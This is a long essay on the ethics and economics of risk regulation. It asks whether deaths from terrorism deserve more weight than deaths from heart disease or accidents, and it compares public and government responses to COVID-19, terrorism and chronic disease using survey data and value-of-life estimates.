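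Mueller and Stewart reply that attacks do not force governments to overreact. After a suicide bombing killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the troops and still won re-election. Support for invading Iraq rose after September 11 but returned to about its earlier level within months, so the public was not demanding that war. They add that more than $1 trillion of extra spending on homeland security has not made Americans feel safer, though they might have felt less safe without it.

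The Iraq example is more convincing, because the Lebanon bombing killed far fewer people and happened abroad. But a president may be likely to start a war even though they are free not to. An airport security chief, who has no control over foreign policy, could reasonably count a probable war as part of the harm from an attack, but a president should not, because they can avoid the war by choosing a more limited response.

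Mueller and Stewart want officials to tell the public how small the risk is. Michael Bloomberg did so as mayor of New York in 2007, when he compared the risk of terrorism to that of lightning and told people to "get a life", and he won re-election two years later. Phillips and Pohl give a reason to doubt that such statements will reduce fear much. In experiments, people who understand the odds still give rare events more weight than their probability justifies, for example treating a 10 percent chance as if it were 18 percent. Phillips and Pohl consider this a systematic error that can lead people to take too many precautions. Voters who know the odds may therefore still demand security measures that cost more than they are worth.

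## Whether a death should count for more because of its cause

Voters who know how rarely terrorists kill Americans may still want the government to spend far more per death on terrorism than on heart disease. Critics who call this irrational may mean that people misjudge how many die, which better figures can correct. Or they may mean that even people who know the figures shouldn't give some deaths more weight than others, which is a moral claim and needs a moral argument.

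In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people to guess how many passengers die in UK rail accidents each year. With extreme answers excluded, the average guess was 99, but the true average was about six. Officials were then considering Automatic Train Protection, a system to stop trains passing red lights. It would cost close to £100 million for each passenger's life it saved, while British regulators otherwise valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million.

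If 99 passengers a year died and the system saved the same share of them, each life saved would cost about £6 million. The false belief that so many die could therefore explain much of the support for the system, but not all of it. Even someone who believed this would have to value preventing a rail death at about six times the official figure, or have some other reason to want the system.

### The case for equal weight

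Suppose a woman has to choose a safety policy without knowing who she is or what will threaten her life. Philosophers say she is choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and they use this idea to test whether a rule is impartial. The economist John Harsanyi used it to defend maximising average welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls thought people behind the veil would be more cautious. Caution makes little difference here, because the worst outcome is an early death whichever cause she faces. If all she wants is to survive, she will choose the policy that minimises total deaths.

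For example, a city of 10 million people has $200 million to spend on two programmes, in portions of $100 million.

| Programme | Deaths prevented by the first $100 million | Deaths prevented by the second $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Security against attacks | 60 | 10 |
| Treatment for heart disease | 50 | 40 |

Splitting the money between security and heart disease prevents 110 deaths, while spending it all on heart disease prevents 90 and spending it all on security prevents 70. If it all goes to security, 40 more people die than if it is split, and the woman's own chance of dying rises by 1 in 250,000.

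Giving deaths unequal weight leads to more deaths only when it changes the decision. If officials count each death in an attack as two deaths, the 10 deaths prevented by the second portion of security spending count as 20. That is still less than the 50 prevented by the first portion of heart treatment, so officials still split the money. They move everything to security only if they give a death in an attack more than five times the weight of a death from heart disease.

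Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that unless society corrects the uneven cost-effectiveness of its safety policies, it will keep paying too much for smaller health gains than it could achieve. Wolff reports signs that the hundreds of millions of pounds Britain had recently spent on railway safety could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads.

Caution on the railways may have caused deaths on the roads. After a derailment at Hatfield killed four people, the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked the track. Services became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, and by one estimate as many as five more people died on the roads in the first month.

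Wolff calls this the irrationality argument and thinks it is too quick. The argument shows that a policy is an inefficient way to reduce deaths, but the policy is irrational only if reducing deaths is its sole aim. One review of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* makes a similar criticism, that he almost always tries to reduce ethical questions to scientific ones.

The veil of ignorance partly meets this objection by giving a moral reason to minimise deaths, but only if the woman cares about nothing except survival. If she would much rather die suddenly than after a year of pain, she might accept a slightly higher chance of dying in return for a lower chance of dying painfully. A good reason for giving deaths unequal weight should therefore matter to someone who could die of either cause.

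Some philosophers reject the veil of ignorance because it hides how risks are distributed. Someone who doesn't know which person they will be would see ten expected deaths among 10 million people as equivalent to ten among the 1,000 neighbours of a factory, although each neighbour faces a much higher risk (1 in 100 rather than 1 in a million).

### Suffering, loss and inequality

In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) accepts that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that they especially dread, cannot control, do not choose to risk, or consider unfairly distributed. But he argues that some of these judgments come from selective attention and confusion and do not justify current policies. He thinks deaths deserve special attention when they follow unusual pain and suffering, place heavy burdens on other people, or produce inequality.

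There is a good case for counting the suffering before a death, since anyone would rather avoid it. Suppose a group values preventing a death at $10 million and would pay another $3 million to prevent the painful illness that precedes one cancer death. Preventing that cancer is then worth 1.3 times as much as preventing a sudden death. But a drug that relieved the pain without saving the patient would also be worth $3 million, so it is clearer to value the illness separately than to give the death a higher weight. Counting suffering would often favour spending on disease over counter-terrorism, because many victims of attacks die quickly and many patients with heart failure are ill for years.

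Some attacks also harm people other than those killed, for example by closing airports and emptying hotels, and this is a reason to spend more on preventing them. But that harm is not proportional to the death toll, and an attack that killed nobody could also close an airport. Analysts should add the harm to the cost of the attack instead of placing a higher value on each death.

Inequality depends on who is at risk, so it is only loosely connected to the cause of death. Concern for people who already face many dangers would justify cleaner air in a poor industrial district. It could also justify protecting particular ethnic or religious groups from targeted attacks, such as the shootings at the Pittsburgh synagogue and the Buffalo supermarket. But it gives little reason to give extra weight to every terrorism death.

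Sunstein is more sceptical about giving weight to control and choice, because few causes of death are entirely uncontrollable or involuntary. An airline passenger cannot control the plane but can choose not to fly, and someone who lives near an earthquake fault can move. Sunstein focuses on how difficult or expensive it is to control the risk. If an airline can fix a faulty door for $50 and its passengers could avoid the danger only by giving up flying, the airline should fix the door. This comparison determines who should act, but it does not make a passenger's death worse than anyone else's.

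### Murder as a wrong

A murderer does something wrong as well as causing a death, and many people think terrorists do something worse. In *Is Terrorism Morally Distinctive?* (2006), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that typical terrorists kill some people to frighten many others, and use that fear to weaken the social order. In *War, Terrorism, and the 'War on Terror'*, Jeff McMahan similarly defines terrorism as deliberately killing or seriously harming innocent people to affect other members of their group.

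Philosophers disagree about whether anything sets terrorism apart. According to *Terrorism and Its Claims to “Distinctive Significance”*, Karen Jones emphasises the damage terrorism does to "basal security", roughly the background sense of safety people rely on in daily life. Virginia Held and David Rodin deny that terrorism is morally distinctive. *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* (2025) raises doubts about existing accounts, including Scheffler's, and allows that Held and Rodin may be right.

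Even if Scheffler is right, preventing a terrorism death does not necessarily deserve more money. Much of what he considers distinctive about terrorism is what terrorists do to survivors. If analysts already count fear and disruption as costs, giving each death extra weight for the same reason would count them twice. The theory also does not match people's stated preferences. A mass shooter with no political aim is not a terrorist by Scheffler's account, yet Americans in Viscusi and Dalafave's survey gave more weight to preventing deaths in mass shootings than in international terrorism.

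The remaining possible reason to count some deaths for more is the wrong done to the person who dies. Wolff compares house fires caused by a rodent gnawing through a wire, an electrician's negligence, and arson. The deaths are equally gruesome, but only some of them are anyone's fault. Suppose a city can fund either wiring safety checks that would prevent 12 deaths or extra policing that would prevent six deaths from arson. If it chooses the police, six more people die. Their families could reasonably ask why those deaths mattered less because nobody was to blame.

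Being murdered may be worse for the victim than dying by accident. The woman behind the veil might accept a slightly higher chance of dying to avoid being used to frighten others, but it is hard to believe she would accept double the chance. When participants in Chilton and colleagues' study considered their own risks, they gave murder less than twice the weight of a pedestrian accident, after allowing for how common each was.

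The wrongness of murder is a much better argument for punishment than for prevention. A state should investigate a killing and try the killer even if doing so prevents no further deaths. Wolff doubts that valuing each life at £1 million could justify what Britain spends on catching murderers or preventing terrorism. But police and courts also provide justice, so dividing their budgets by the number of lives they save makes them look more wasteful than they are. Justice is a stronger reason to prosecute a bomb-maker than to screen millions of innocent passengers.

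Wolff also suggests that people give priority to malice partly because it is unpredictable. When arsonists are at large, nobody can say where the next fire will start. This unpredictability is a reason to collect intelligence and plan for a wide range of death tolls, but it does not make any one death worse. It is also not specific to malice, since a new virus is at least as unpredictable, and Wolff gives the example of a killer shark.

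### Imposed and chosen risks

The state forbids people to take the law into their own hands, so it arguably owes them protection against violence. It may owe less to a mountaineer, who has chosen a risk and enjoys taking it. Friedman's survey suggests that many Americans hold similar views about the government's responsibilities.

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, sets out a moral theory that supports treating deaths differently according to their cause. On this view, morality concerns how people should relate to one another more than which outcomes they should bring about, so the main question about a risk is whether some people may impose it on others, and on what terms.

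Pollution is the clearest example. In *At Risk with No Benefit*, Waisman (2025) considers people who fish for food in a river that a meat processing plant pollutes. They may die so that the plant's customers, workers and shareholders can benefit. Suppose a $12 million regulation would spare 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which each would pay $100 to avoid. The benefit is $10 million, so standard cost-benefit analysis rejects the regulation, whether those people are the plant's customers, who would pay for the regulation through higher prices, or fishers who gain nothing from the plant.

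Waisman thinks this method is easier to defend for customers, because they benefit from a product and tend to pay to make it safer. Contractualism, a theory that tests rules by whether each person could accept them, is one way to account for the difference. If 1.2 million customers split the $12 million, each pays $10, while each fisher would pay $100 to remove the risk he faces. Each fisher has a stronger complaint than any customer, so the regulation should go ahead.

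A contractualist who reasons this way sets no limit on total cost. If 12 million customers each paid $10, the contractualist would approve spending $120 million to prevent one expected death, even though the same money could prevent 12 deaths at $10 million each.

Comparing complaints provides little support for giving deaths from terrorism extra weight. Since 1975, the average American's annual risk of being killed by terrorism has been about 1 in 4 million. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is worth $2.50 a year to each person. Domestic counter-terrorism spending of $115 billion costs each American about $350. The risk would be higher without this spending, but to be worth $350 to each person, the spending would have to remove a risk about 140 times that average. Nearly everyone both pays for counter-terrorism and is protected by it, so no separate group bears the danger for other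 people's benefit, as the fishers do.

Terrorists impose a risk on everyone else, but taxpayers pay for airport screening. When a government decides how to spend taxes, the person whom screening would save and the person whom heart treatment would save both want help against a danger that taxpayers did not create. The state should run counter-terrorism because it has a duty to protect people from violence and citizens cannot run it themselves. However, that duty does not determine how many other deaths the state should leave unprevented to do so.

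Choice can also matter because a ban on a chosen activity, such as mountaineering, would take away something that people value, and a cost-benefit analysis should include that loss. But many deaths from heart disease are partly caused by inherited high cholesterol or air pollution, so it would be unfair to treat the whole disease as a chosen risk.

### Blame and shame

Wolff also compares two train derailments that kill the same number of people. Faulty track maintenance causes the first. The second happens when a car bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and ends up in the path of a train. Even if both accidents are equally likely, people will blame the rail industry much more for the first and may feel sorry for the industry after the second.

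Standard risk analysis multiplies a hazard by its probability, so it treats the two derailments alike. Wolff proposes adding the cause of the hazard as a third basic variable. People can react to any of the three with fear, blame or shame. For example, an accident may outrage people because it was someone's fault, because it killed many people, or because such accidents happen too often. The model describes how people think, and Wolff deliberately takes no view on which of these reactions should influence policy.

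When a company is to blame for bad maintenance, the right response is usually better maintenance, and perhaps a fine or a prosecution. More spending on safety may also be justified, because a company that neglects one stretch of track may be neglecting others. As with any accident that signals further danger, this extra spending can be justified without giving each death more weight.

Shame is harder to assess. Wolff notes that people may feel ashamed to live in a rich country where a train driver's mistake at a red light can still cause a crash. A rail company may also spend heavily on safety because no manager wants to be in charge when a crash happens. This can make sense for the company, which has no power to spend its safety budget on hospitals instead.

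A government has more choice. If it gives rail deaths extra weight to protect its reputation, it protects officials and lets more people die on the roads. Citizens' shame is real, but it depends on what they know. If they learned that the same money could save ten times as many people on the roads, they might be more ashamed of not spending it there than of the occasional train crash.

### Whether unfounded fear should count

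The arguments so far concern deaths that policy could prevent, but Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, imagines a case with no deaths to prevent. All 1,000 adults in Happyville believe that a natural contaminant in their drinking water may be causing cancer, and each would really pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

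Portney, an economist, asked readers whether the annual benefit of removing the contaminant was $1 million, zero or something in between. Economists generally measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which points to $1 million. Someone who counts only deaths and illnesses prevented would answer zero. Portney did not give an answer.

In *Fear Assessment*, Adler (2004) proposes a way to reach a figure in between. Regulators often put a price on a day of headaches or coughing, but almost never on a day of fear, although fear also makes people's lives worse. He would estimate how many "fear-days" a policy would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price from surveys. If Happyville's 1,000 residents each spend 50 days a year frightened and a fear-day is priced at $4, removing all the fear is worth $200,000 a year. The residents would pay more because they think they are also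 buying protection from cancer, which the treatment cannot provide.

Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, reaches a similar position from a general theory of welfare, in which well-being depends on both actual and perceived risk. A simple version is:

expected harm = actual risk × harm of death + fear caused by perceived risk

*Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (Johansson-Stenman, 2003), an earlier version, states the underlying principle that policy should aim at people's expected welfare instead of their preferences, which sometimes implies a degree of paternalism. The theory also applies when people worry too little. If a meal does $2 of expected damage to someone's health and they think it does 50 cents, a tax of $1.50 would make them choose as if they knew the true figure.

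False beliefs also change behaviour. In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) call a director populist if he maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs and paternalistic if he uses his own. They find that a paternalistic director, like a populist one, may pay to clean the water. Suppose each resident also spends $300 a year on bottled water and would stop if the town installed a treatment system. Ending that spending would save $300,000 a year, and adding the value of Adler's fear-days brings the total benefit to $500,000. A system costing $400,000 a year would then be worth buying even though the water is harmless, but one costing $900,000 would not.

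The obvious alternative is to tell people the truth. In work on terrorism, Sunstein recommends trying that first, then acting to reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. Wolff thinks information campaigns are expensive and rarely more than marginally effective when people distrust the government, scientists and the media. He suspects that the cheapest way to reduce public anxiety may sometimes be to spend huge sums on nearly useless safety devices, and wonders whether a life jacket has recently saved anyone on an ordinary commercial flight.

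But people who distrust officials may not trust the treatment system either, and some might take its installation as proof that the water was dangerous. Giving weight to fear also rewards anyone who spreads it, including companies that sell security equipment. Some fears deserve no weight. If Happyville's residents were frightened of a harmless family of immigrants, their relief would be a poor reason to drive the family out.

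Portney then supposes that a factory had released the same harmless substance and the residents sued. Would a reader who put the benefit of removing it at $1 million also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages? Someone could think the town should pay to calm its residents and still deny that the factory owes them anything for a mistaken belief, because the size of a benefit does not determine who has a duty to provide it.

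Fear of terrorism could easily cost more than deaths from it. In 2021, 36 percent of Americans told Gallup they were worried that they or a relative would become a victim. If that represents about 95 million adults, and each has ten fearful days a year at $5 a day, the fear costs nearly $5 billion a year. The 28 deaths in 2025 come to about $400 million at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The ten days and the $5 are guesses, and only fear that a policy would reduce counts as a benefit.

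Even if fear does that much harm, it does not justify giving each death more weight, because fear is not proportional to the number of victims and a policy can reduce it without saving anyone. Officials can compare airport screening with cheaper ways to reassure people if they count fear separately, but not if they account for it by raising the value of each death.

### Testing a weight

Officials who want to respect public preferences need to know which preferences express a considered moral view. One test is whether people still give some deaths extra weight when they have correct information. In Viscusi's survey, which stated how many deaths each policy would prevent, respondents gave terrorism deaths more weight than natural-disaster deaths but not more than traffic deaths, so only the preference over natural-disaster deaths passes. The test is limited because people may not believe the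 information, as in Happyville. Officials then have to guess what people would want if they did believe it.

A weight should also stay roughly the same when researchers change the wording of the question or the size of the risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein warn that people may value eliminating a feared risk about equally even when its probability differs by a factor of 20 or more. If someone would pay $100 to remove either a risk of 1 in 100,000 or a risk of 1 in 2 million, the implied values of preventing one death are $10 million and $200 million, respectively. A researcher who compared the second figure with an ordinary value of a statistical life of $10 million would report a weight of 20, mostly because of the risk size used in the question.

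The preference for saving the young partly passes this test. It appears in many surveys, but its size varies too much for an official to responsibly use Cropper and colleagues' ratio of seven to one.

The most demanding test is to tell people how many more deaths the preference would allow. Many people will say yes when asked whether their city should spend more to stop terrorists. They should also be told that spending the whole $200 million on security would prevent 70 deaths, while splitting it would prevent 110. Erlandsson's experiments suggest that many people change their minds when they see such figures. Most participants chose to treat women over men when both options treated the same number of patients, but not when that meant treating fewer patients.

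In surveys that stated the number of deaths, most people would not accept a large increase in total deaths to avoid a particular cause, although a substantial minority would. Counting some feared deaths up to about twice as much as other deaths might pass all three tests. Equal budgets for terrorism and heart disease would imply counting a death from terrorism about 10,000 times as much as one from heart disease, which has no comparable support.

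Giving some deaths more weight than others can be unjust even if the voters who favor it know all the figures, answer consistently and accept the extra deaths that would result. Suppose most voters met these tests and wanted the deaths of an unpopular minority to count half as much as other deaths. A government should still refuse to act on their preference. Besides a preference that passes the tests, officials need a reason for the weight that they could honestly give to the people it would leave unprotected.

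## COVID-19 compared with terrorism and chronic disease

By early 2025, COVID-19 had killed more than 1.2 million people in the United States, according to *5 years after COVID, Americans are split* (Rudy, 2025). That is about 400 times the death toll of September 11, and roughly the number of Americans heart disease kills in 21 months. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, as heart disease does, and nobody intended the deaths. But it was also new and frightening, like a terrorist attack, and governments responded by restricting daily life. The pandemic is therefore a rough test of which features of a cause of death attract concern, although COVID-19 is contagious and the other two are not.

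### Concern in the first weeks

*Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world* (Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April 2020. Participants said how worried they were, how likely they and their families were to catch the virus, and how serious it was. On a combined scale with a maximum of 7, national averages ranged only from 4.78 to 5.45, with Britain highest and Spain second. The country people lived in accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in their answers, even though Italy had locked down its whole population and Sweden relied mostly on advice.

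People saw more risk if they had had the virus, thought they might have had it, or had heard about it from friends and family. The most important predictor was individualism, which the researchers measured with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." People who agreed saw less risk. Their dislike of government action may have led them to play down the virus, or they may have objected to the restrictions because they already thought the risk was low.

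The combined scale also mixes how likely people thought infection was with how worried they were. A high British score could mean that the British thought infection more likely, found it more frightening, or both.

*Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour* (Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,591 people in the United States between 11 and 16 March 2020, the week the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. On average, participants put their own chance of infection at 43 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers questioned 375 of them again about five days later, their estimates had risen. But participants consistently thought the average American was more likely to catch the virus than they were. They were young, with a median age of 30, but age explained only 0.5 percent of the differences in how much safer they thought they were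 than others.

Americans also thought they were safer than average from terrorism in November 2001, when they greatly overestimated their own risk. The estimate of 43 for COVID-19 was not too high, at least in the long run, because a large majority of American adults have since had the virus, according to *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025). People can apparently think they are safer than others whether or not they greatly exaggerate the danger.

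Concern about COVID-19 did not immediately displace concern about terrorism. *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* (Poushter and Fagan, 2020) reports a March 2020 survey of 1,000 Americans. Seventy-nine percent called infectious disease a major threat to the country and 73 percent said the same of terrorism, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Respondents could call both a major threat, so the small gap does not mean they considered the two dangers almost equal.

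### Exponential growth

Some commentators played down the virus in early 2020 by comparing its death toll with those of flu and car crashes. According to *Partisan Divergence in Fertility Change Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Republican politicians and right-leaning media repeatedly said it was just like the flu. These comparisons were at first correct about deaths so far, but they were misleading because each infected person can infect several others, so deaths can grow exponentially.

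New infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days in the week of 10 to 16 March, according to *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020). If deaths grow at that rate, the number of deaths a day after t days is:

deaths a day = starting deaths a day × 2^(t ÷ 3)

The table starts with ten deaths a day and compares the results with average daily deaths from other causes in 2025.

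| Days from the start | Deaths a day | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Far fewer than influenza and pneumonia (155) |
| 12 | 160 | About the same as influenza and pneumonia |
| 24 | 2,560 | More than heart disease (1,900) |
| 30 | 10,240 | More than five times heart disease |

Deaths also lag behind infections. Suppose daily infections double every three days, and people who die do so three weeks after catching the virus. By the day ten people die, daily infections have doubled seven times since those people caught the virus. Even if nobody else caught it from that day on, deaths would still rise to 1,280 a day within three weeks.

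But a growth rate can also be a poor forecast. Ten deaths a day become 10,240 after a month if they double every three days, but only 320 if they double every six. Health authorities were testing more people in March 2020, so recorded infections probably grew faster than actual ones. People also change their behaviour. The United States recorded 88,243 COVID-19 deaths from February through May 2020, far fewer than the 300,000 that a month at 10,000 a day would have produced.

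Terrorism does not grow this way. An attack can show that the risk is higher than officials thought, and in the earlier example one attack that killed 3,000 people raised the expected annual toll about fivefold. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold every week. Governments therefore had a good reason to act against COVID-19 while it was still killing fewer people than flu, even if a COVID-19 death is given no more weight than any other.

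Most respondents in repeated surveys in Hong Kong evidently understood that low infection numbers could be a result of precautions, even though success can make precautions look unnecessary. *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* reports that between 87 and 93 percent thought they would probably catch the virus if nobody took precautions, while only 19 to 42 percent thought so given the measures in place.

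Defenders of counter-terrorism spending make a similar argument, but it is much easier to check in the case of a virus. Infections number in the thousands or millions, and researchers can see within weeks whether their growth slows after a change in behaviour. Large terrorist attacks are so rare that a decade without one is only weak evidence that airport screening works.

### Concern as deaths mounted

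The most detailed record of how fear changed comes from Britain. For *Are you afraid of COVID-19?*, Phillips, Hallingberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 11,113 adults in March and April 2020 and questioned them again over the next two years. Their fear score combines how harmful people thought the virus would be, how scared and worried they were, and how often they thought about it.

| Survey | Fear of COVID-19 (0 to 13) | Perceived chance of infection (0 to 3) |
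|---|---|---|
| March to April 2020 | 9.01 | 1.59 |
| 3 months later | 6.84 | 1.23 |
| 12 months later | 6.73 | 0.89 |
| 18 months later | 6.04 | 1.17 |
| 24 months later | 5.16 | 1.55 |

In spring 2022 people rated their chance of catching the virus about as high as they had at the start of the pandemic, but they feared the virus much less. Vaccines are an obvious explanation. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of infection, and a vaccine lowers their risk of dying if infected from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Their overall risk of dying from the virus falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, even though their chance of infection has not changed.

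But more than half of the fall in fear came in the first three months, before anyone had a vaccine. Infections had dropped after the first lockdown, which gave people a good reason to be less afraid that summer. They may also have got used to the danger. Phillips and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Their participants were also mostly women over 50 in Wales, and about two-thirds of the participants had left the study by the end.

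Fear and other personal factors predicted precautions better as time passed. The researchers' statistical models explained 11 percent of the variation in behaviour after three months and 31 percent after two years. One possible reason is that in 2020 the law required people to stay at home even if they were not afraid, while by 2022 they could decide for themselves.

In the United States, the share of people who considered COVID-19 a major threat to the population's health fell from 67 percent in July 2020 to 21 percent in October 2024. Some decline in concern was warranted, because the risk of severe illness was far lower by 2024 than at the height of the pandemic. The total number of deaths rose enormously over that period, but past deaths do not make the virus more dangerous to the living, so the decline does not by itself show psychic numbing.

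*Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked people's perceived risk of infection from March to August 2020. Perceived risk fell until May and then rose again, and it was higher when the virus was more common where they lived. This is evidence that people kept responding to the danger they faced, but it does not show how much they cared about strangers who died, the main subject of theories of numbing.

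### Party differences

Most Republicans and Democrats agreed with the first restrictions, but their views soon diverged. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) analysed 13,334 survey responses collected in five rounds from April 2020 to February 2021. Republicans and Democrats differed in the precautions they took, how worried they were, and how many Americans they expected to die. These gaps did not narrow as better information became available. Data from more than 35 million smartphones also showed lasting differences between Republican and Democratic counties in how often people left home, after allowing for local infections, population density and weather.

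Large gaps remained among people who were 65 or older or had a high-risk medical condition. A mistake about the virus could have killed them, so they had the strongest reason to learn the facts.

In Friedman's 2017 survey of 100 risks, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats were about equally good at telling which of two causes killed more people. Those questions were about deaths that had already happened, mostly from familiar causes. In 2020, people had to predict deaths from a new disease, and politicians were giving them conflicting forecasts.

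The party gap largely disappeared among people who followed news outlets from across the political spectrum. Forty-six percent of Democrats regularly watched Fox News, and 42 percent of Republicans followed both Fox and at least one more-liberal outlet. One-sided news may therefore have created the gap, which would challenge Pachur's finding that the media have little effect on people's estimates of deaths. Coverage may matter more for a new disease, because people have few cases among their friends and family to judge by. But Fan and colleagues did not assign anyone to watch a particular channel, and people who choose varied news may be more moderate to begin with.

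The partisan gap has persisted since the emergency ended. Tyson and colleagues report that in October 2024, about six in ten Republicans said COVID-19 was now no worse than a cold or flu, while 76 percent of Democrats said it was worse.

### Features of the three causes

The table compares the September 11 attacks, the first year of COVID-19 and heart disease on features that earlier theories use to explain concern.

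| Feature | September 11 | COVID-19 in 2020 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New method of attack | New virus | Familiar |
| Dread | Little control, catastrophic | Some control, catastrophic | Some control, not catastrophic |
| Intent | Deliberate | None | None |
| Clustering | Nearly 3,000 deaths in one morning | Waves lasting weeks or months | Steady |
| Victims' age | Mostly working age | 81% were 65 or older | 82% were 65 or older |
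| Visibility | Live television, named victims | Mostly hidden in hospitals and care homes | Mostly hidden |
| Enemy to blame | Al-Qaeda | No agreed culprit | None, or victims' own habits |

Victims' ages cannot explain why governments reacted so differently to COVID-19 and heart disease, because the two age profiles are almost identical. The COVID-19 figure covers deaths from February through May 2020, when governments imposed some of their strictest measures. Governments closed schools and businesses to protect people who were mostly old, even though people may well prefer to save the young.

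A threat can draw a huge response even if nobody intended it. In 2017, Friedman's respondents gave biological terrorism a higher priority than pandemics. Three years later, COVID-19, which nobody was known to have started deliberately, disrupted daily life more than any terrorist attack had. Intent may matter more when people rank hypothetical threats than when thousands of people are already dying.

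Visible victims do not seem necessary for such a response, since few people saw anyone die of COVID-19, and hospitals often kept even relatives away. The public saw photographs of crowded wards and temporary morgues, but these rarely identified anyone.

Novelty and dread fit the record of public concern better. People were most afraid when the virus was new, scientists understood it poorly and nobody had a vaccine. But the future death toll was also most uncertain then, and the case for caution was strongest. Both fear and careful forecasting would have led to more concern in March 2020 than in 2022, so the timing alone cannot show how much concern depended on emotion.

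People still blamed others for spreading the virus. *Should governments moralize health?* describes an experiment in which vaccinated participants judged people who might have infected others. The participants held unvaccinated suspects more responsible and considered them less moral and trustworthy. People mainly blame a terrorist attack on a small group of outsiders, which can unite a country, but they can blame their neighbours for spreading a virus. In the 2024 survey by Tyson and colleagues, 72 percent of Americans said the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together.

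### Days that matched September 11

On the worst days of the winter of 2020–21, COVID-19 killed more than 3,000 Americans. People often remarked that as many people died on each of these days as on September 11, without a similar reaction. If nearly all of the 88,243 deaths up to 30 May 2020 came after mid-March, then about every two and a half days the first wave also killed as many people as the attacks had.

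The remark is fair if it is about shock and public mourning. September 11 has an annual ceremony, while most Americans could not name the deadliest day of the pandemic. Numbing may be part of the reason, and so may the lack of surprise. A day with 3,000 deaths often followed one with nearly as many, so people learned little from it. The September 11 attacks followed a day with no such deaths and changed what people thought could happen.

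The remark is wrong if "reaction" means what governments did. They closed schools, restaurants and places of worship, and many told people to stay at home. The CARES Act, which Congress passed in March 2020, provided about $2 trillion in relief. That is about 70 percent of the Stimson Center's estimate for 16 years of federal counter-terrorism spending, including wars, and about 600 times the 2017 budget of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

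Heart disease has not prompted comparable measures, mainly because they would not work against it. People with an infection protect others by staying at home, but people with high blood pressure do not, because the condition is not contagious. Contagion also strengthens the moral case for restrictions, because infected people impose a risk on others who may not have agreed to it.

Relief spending is a poor measure of what governments paid to prevent deaths. Much of it replaced wages and kept businesses from failing, and some would have been needed even without restrictions because frightened customers were staying away. Lost economic output is a better starting point. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020) used an early model to estimate that social distancing would cost an average of $5.85 million for each life saved.

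That is less than the value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million that federal agencies were using. On these figures, the response was expensive because it could save so many people, not because a COVID-19 death mattered more than any other. By contrast, Mueller and Stewart's estimates imply that domestic counter-terrorism costs about $10 billion to $19 billion for each death prevented, although the spending also prevents other damage.

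### The value of older lives

The conclusion that social distancing was worth its cost depends on how much value an analyst places on preventing the death of an old person. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, compared three common methods. (Shogren was also a co-author of the Thunström study.)

The simplest method uses a VSL of $10.63 million at every age. The second gives each year of life the same value. The researchers divided $10.63 million by the average remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, discounted at 3 percent a year, and got $455,484 per year. They then multiplied this by the discounted years each age group had left. The third method follows wage studies in which the VSL peaks in middle age. Those studies provide no evidence beyond age 62, so the researchers assumed that the value stays constant after that.

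| Age at death | Same value at every age | Same value per year of life | Peak in middle age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | $10.63 million | $11.76 million | $8.50 million |
| 45–54 | $10.63 million | $9.19 million | $10.72 million |
| 65–74 | $10.63 million | $5.68 million | $8.15 million |
| 85 and over | $10.63 million | $2.03 million | $8.15 million |
| Average COVID-19 death | $10.63 million | $4.47 million | $8.31 million |

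Robinson's later summary in *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) puts the last average slightly higher, at $8.5 million.

Thunström and colleagues estimated that social distancing would save 1.24 million lives and cost $7.2 trillion. The estimated benefit is $13.2 trillion by the first method, $5.5 trillion by the second and $10.3 trillion by the third. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost by every method except the second, in which every year of life has the same value.

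Yet a moderate allowance for dread or suffering would reverse that failure. Robinson and colleagues note that some research suggests people may value preventing feared and poorly understood deaths up to twice as highly as preventing other deaths. Doubling the $4.47 million average would raise the benefit to about $11.1 trillion. But 93 percent of COVID-19 death certificates also listed other conditions. If the people who died had only half as many years left as others their age, the value per death would fall to about $2.2 million before any allowance for dread.

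Estimates of what social distancing achieves differ even more than the values placed on life. Another study in the comparison, by Acemoglu and colleagues, implies that a uniform lockdown would save 8.7 million lives and cost $2.15 trillion, or about $250,000 per life. That number of lives seems too high, because even if every American had caught the virus, it would have had to kill 2.7 percent of them. Still, the estimate shows that a disagreement between epidemic models can matter more than a disagreement about the value of an 80-year-old's life.

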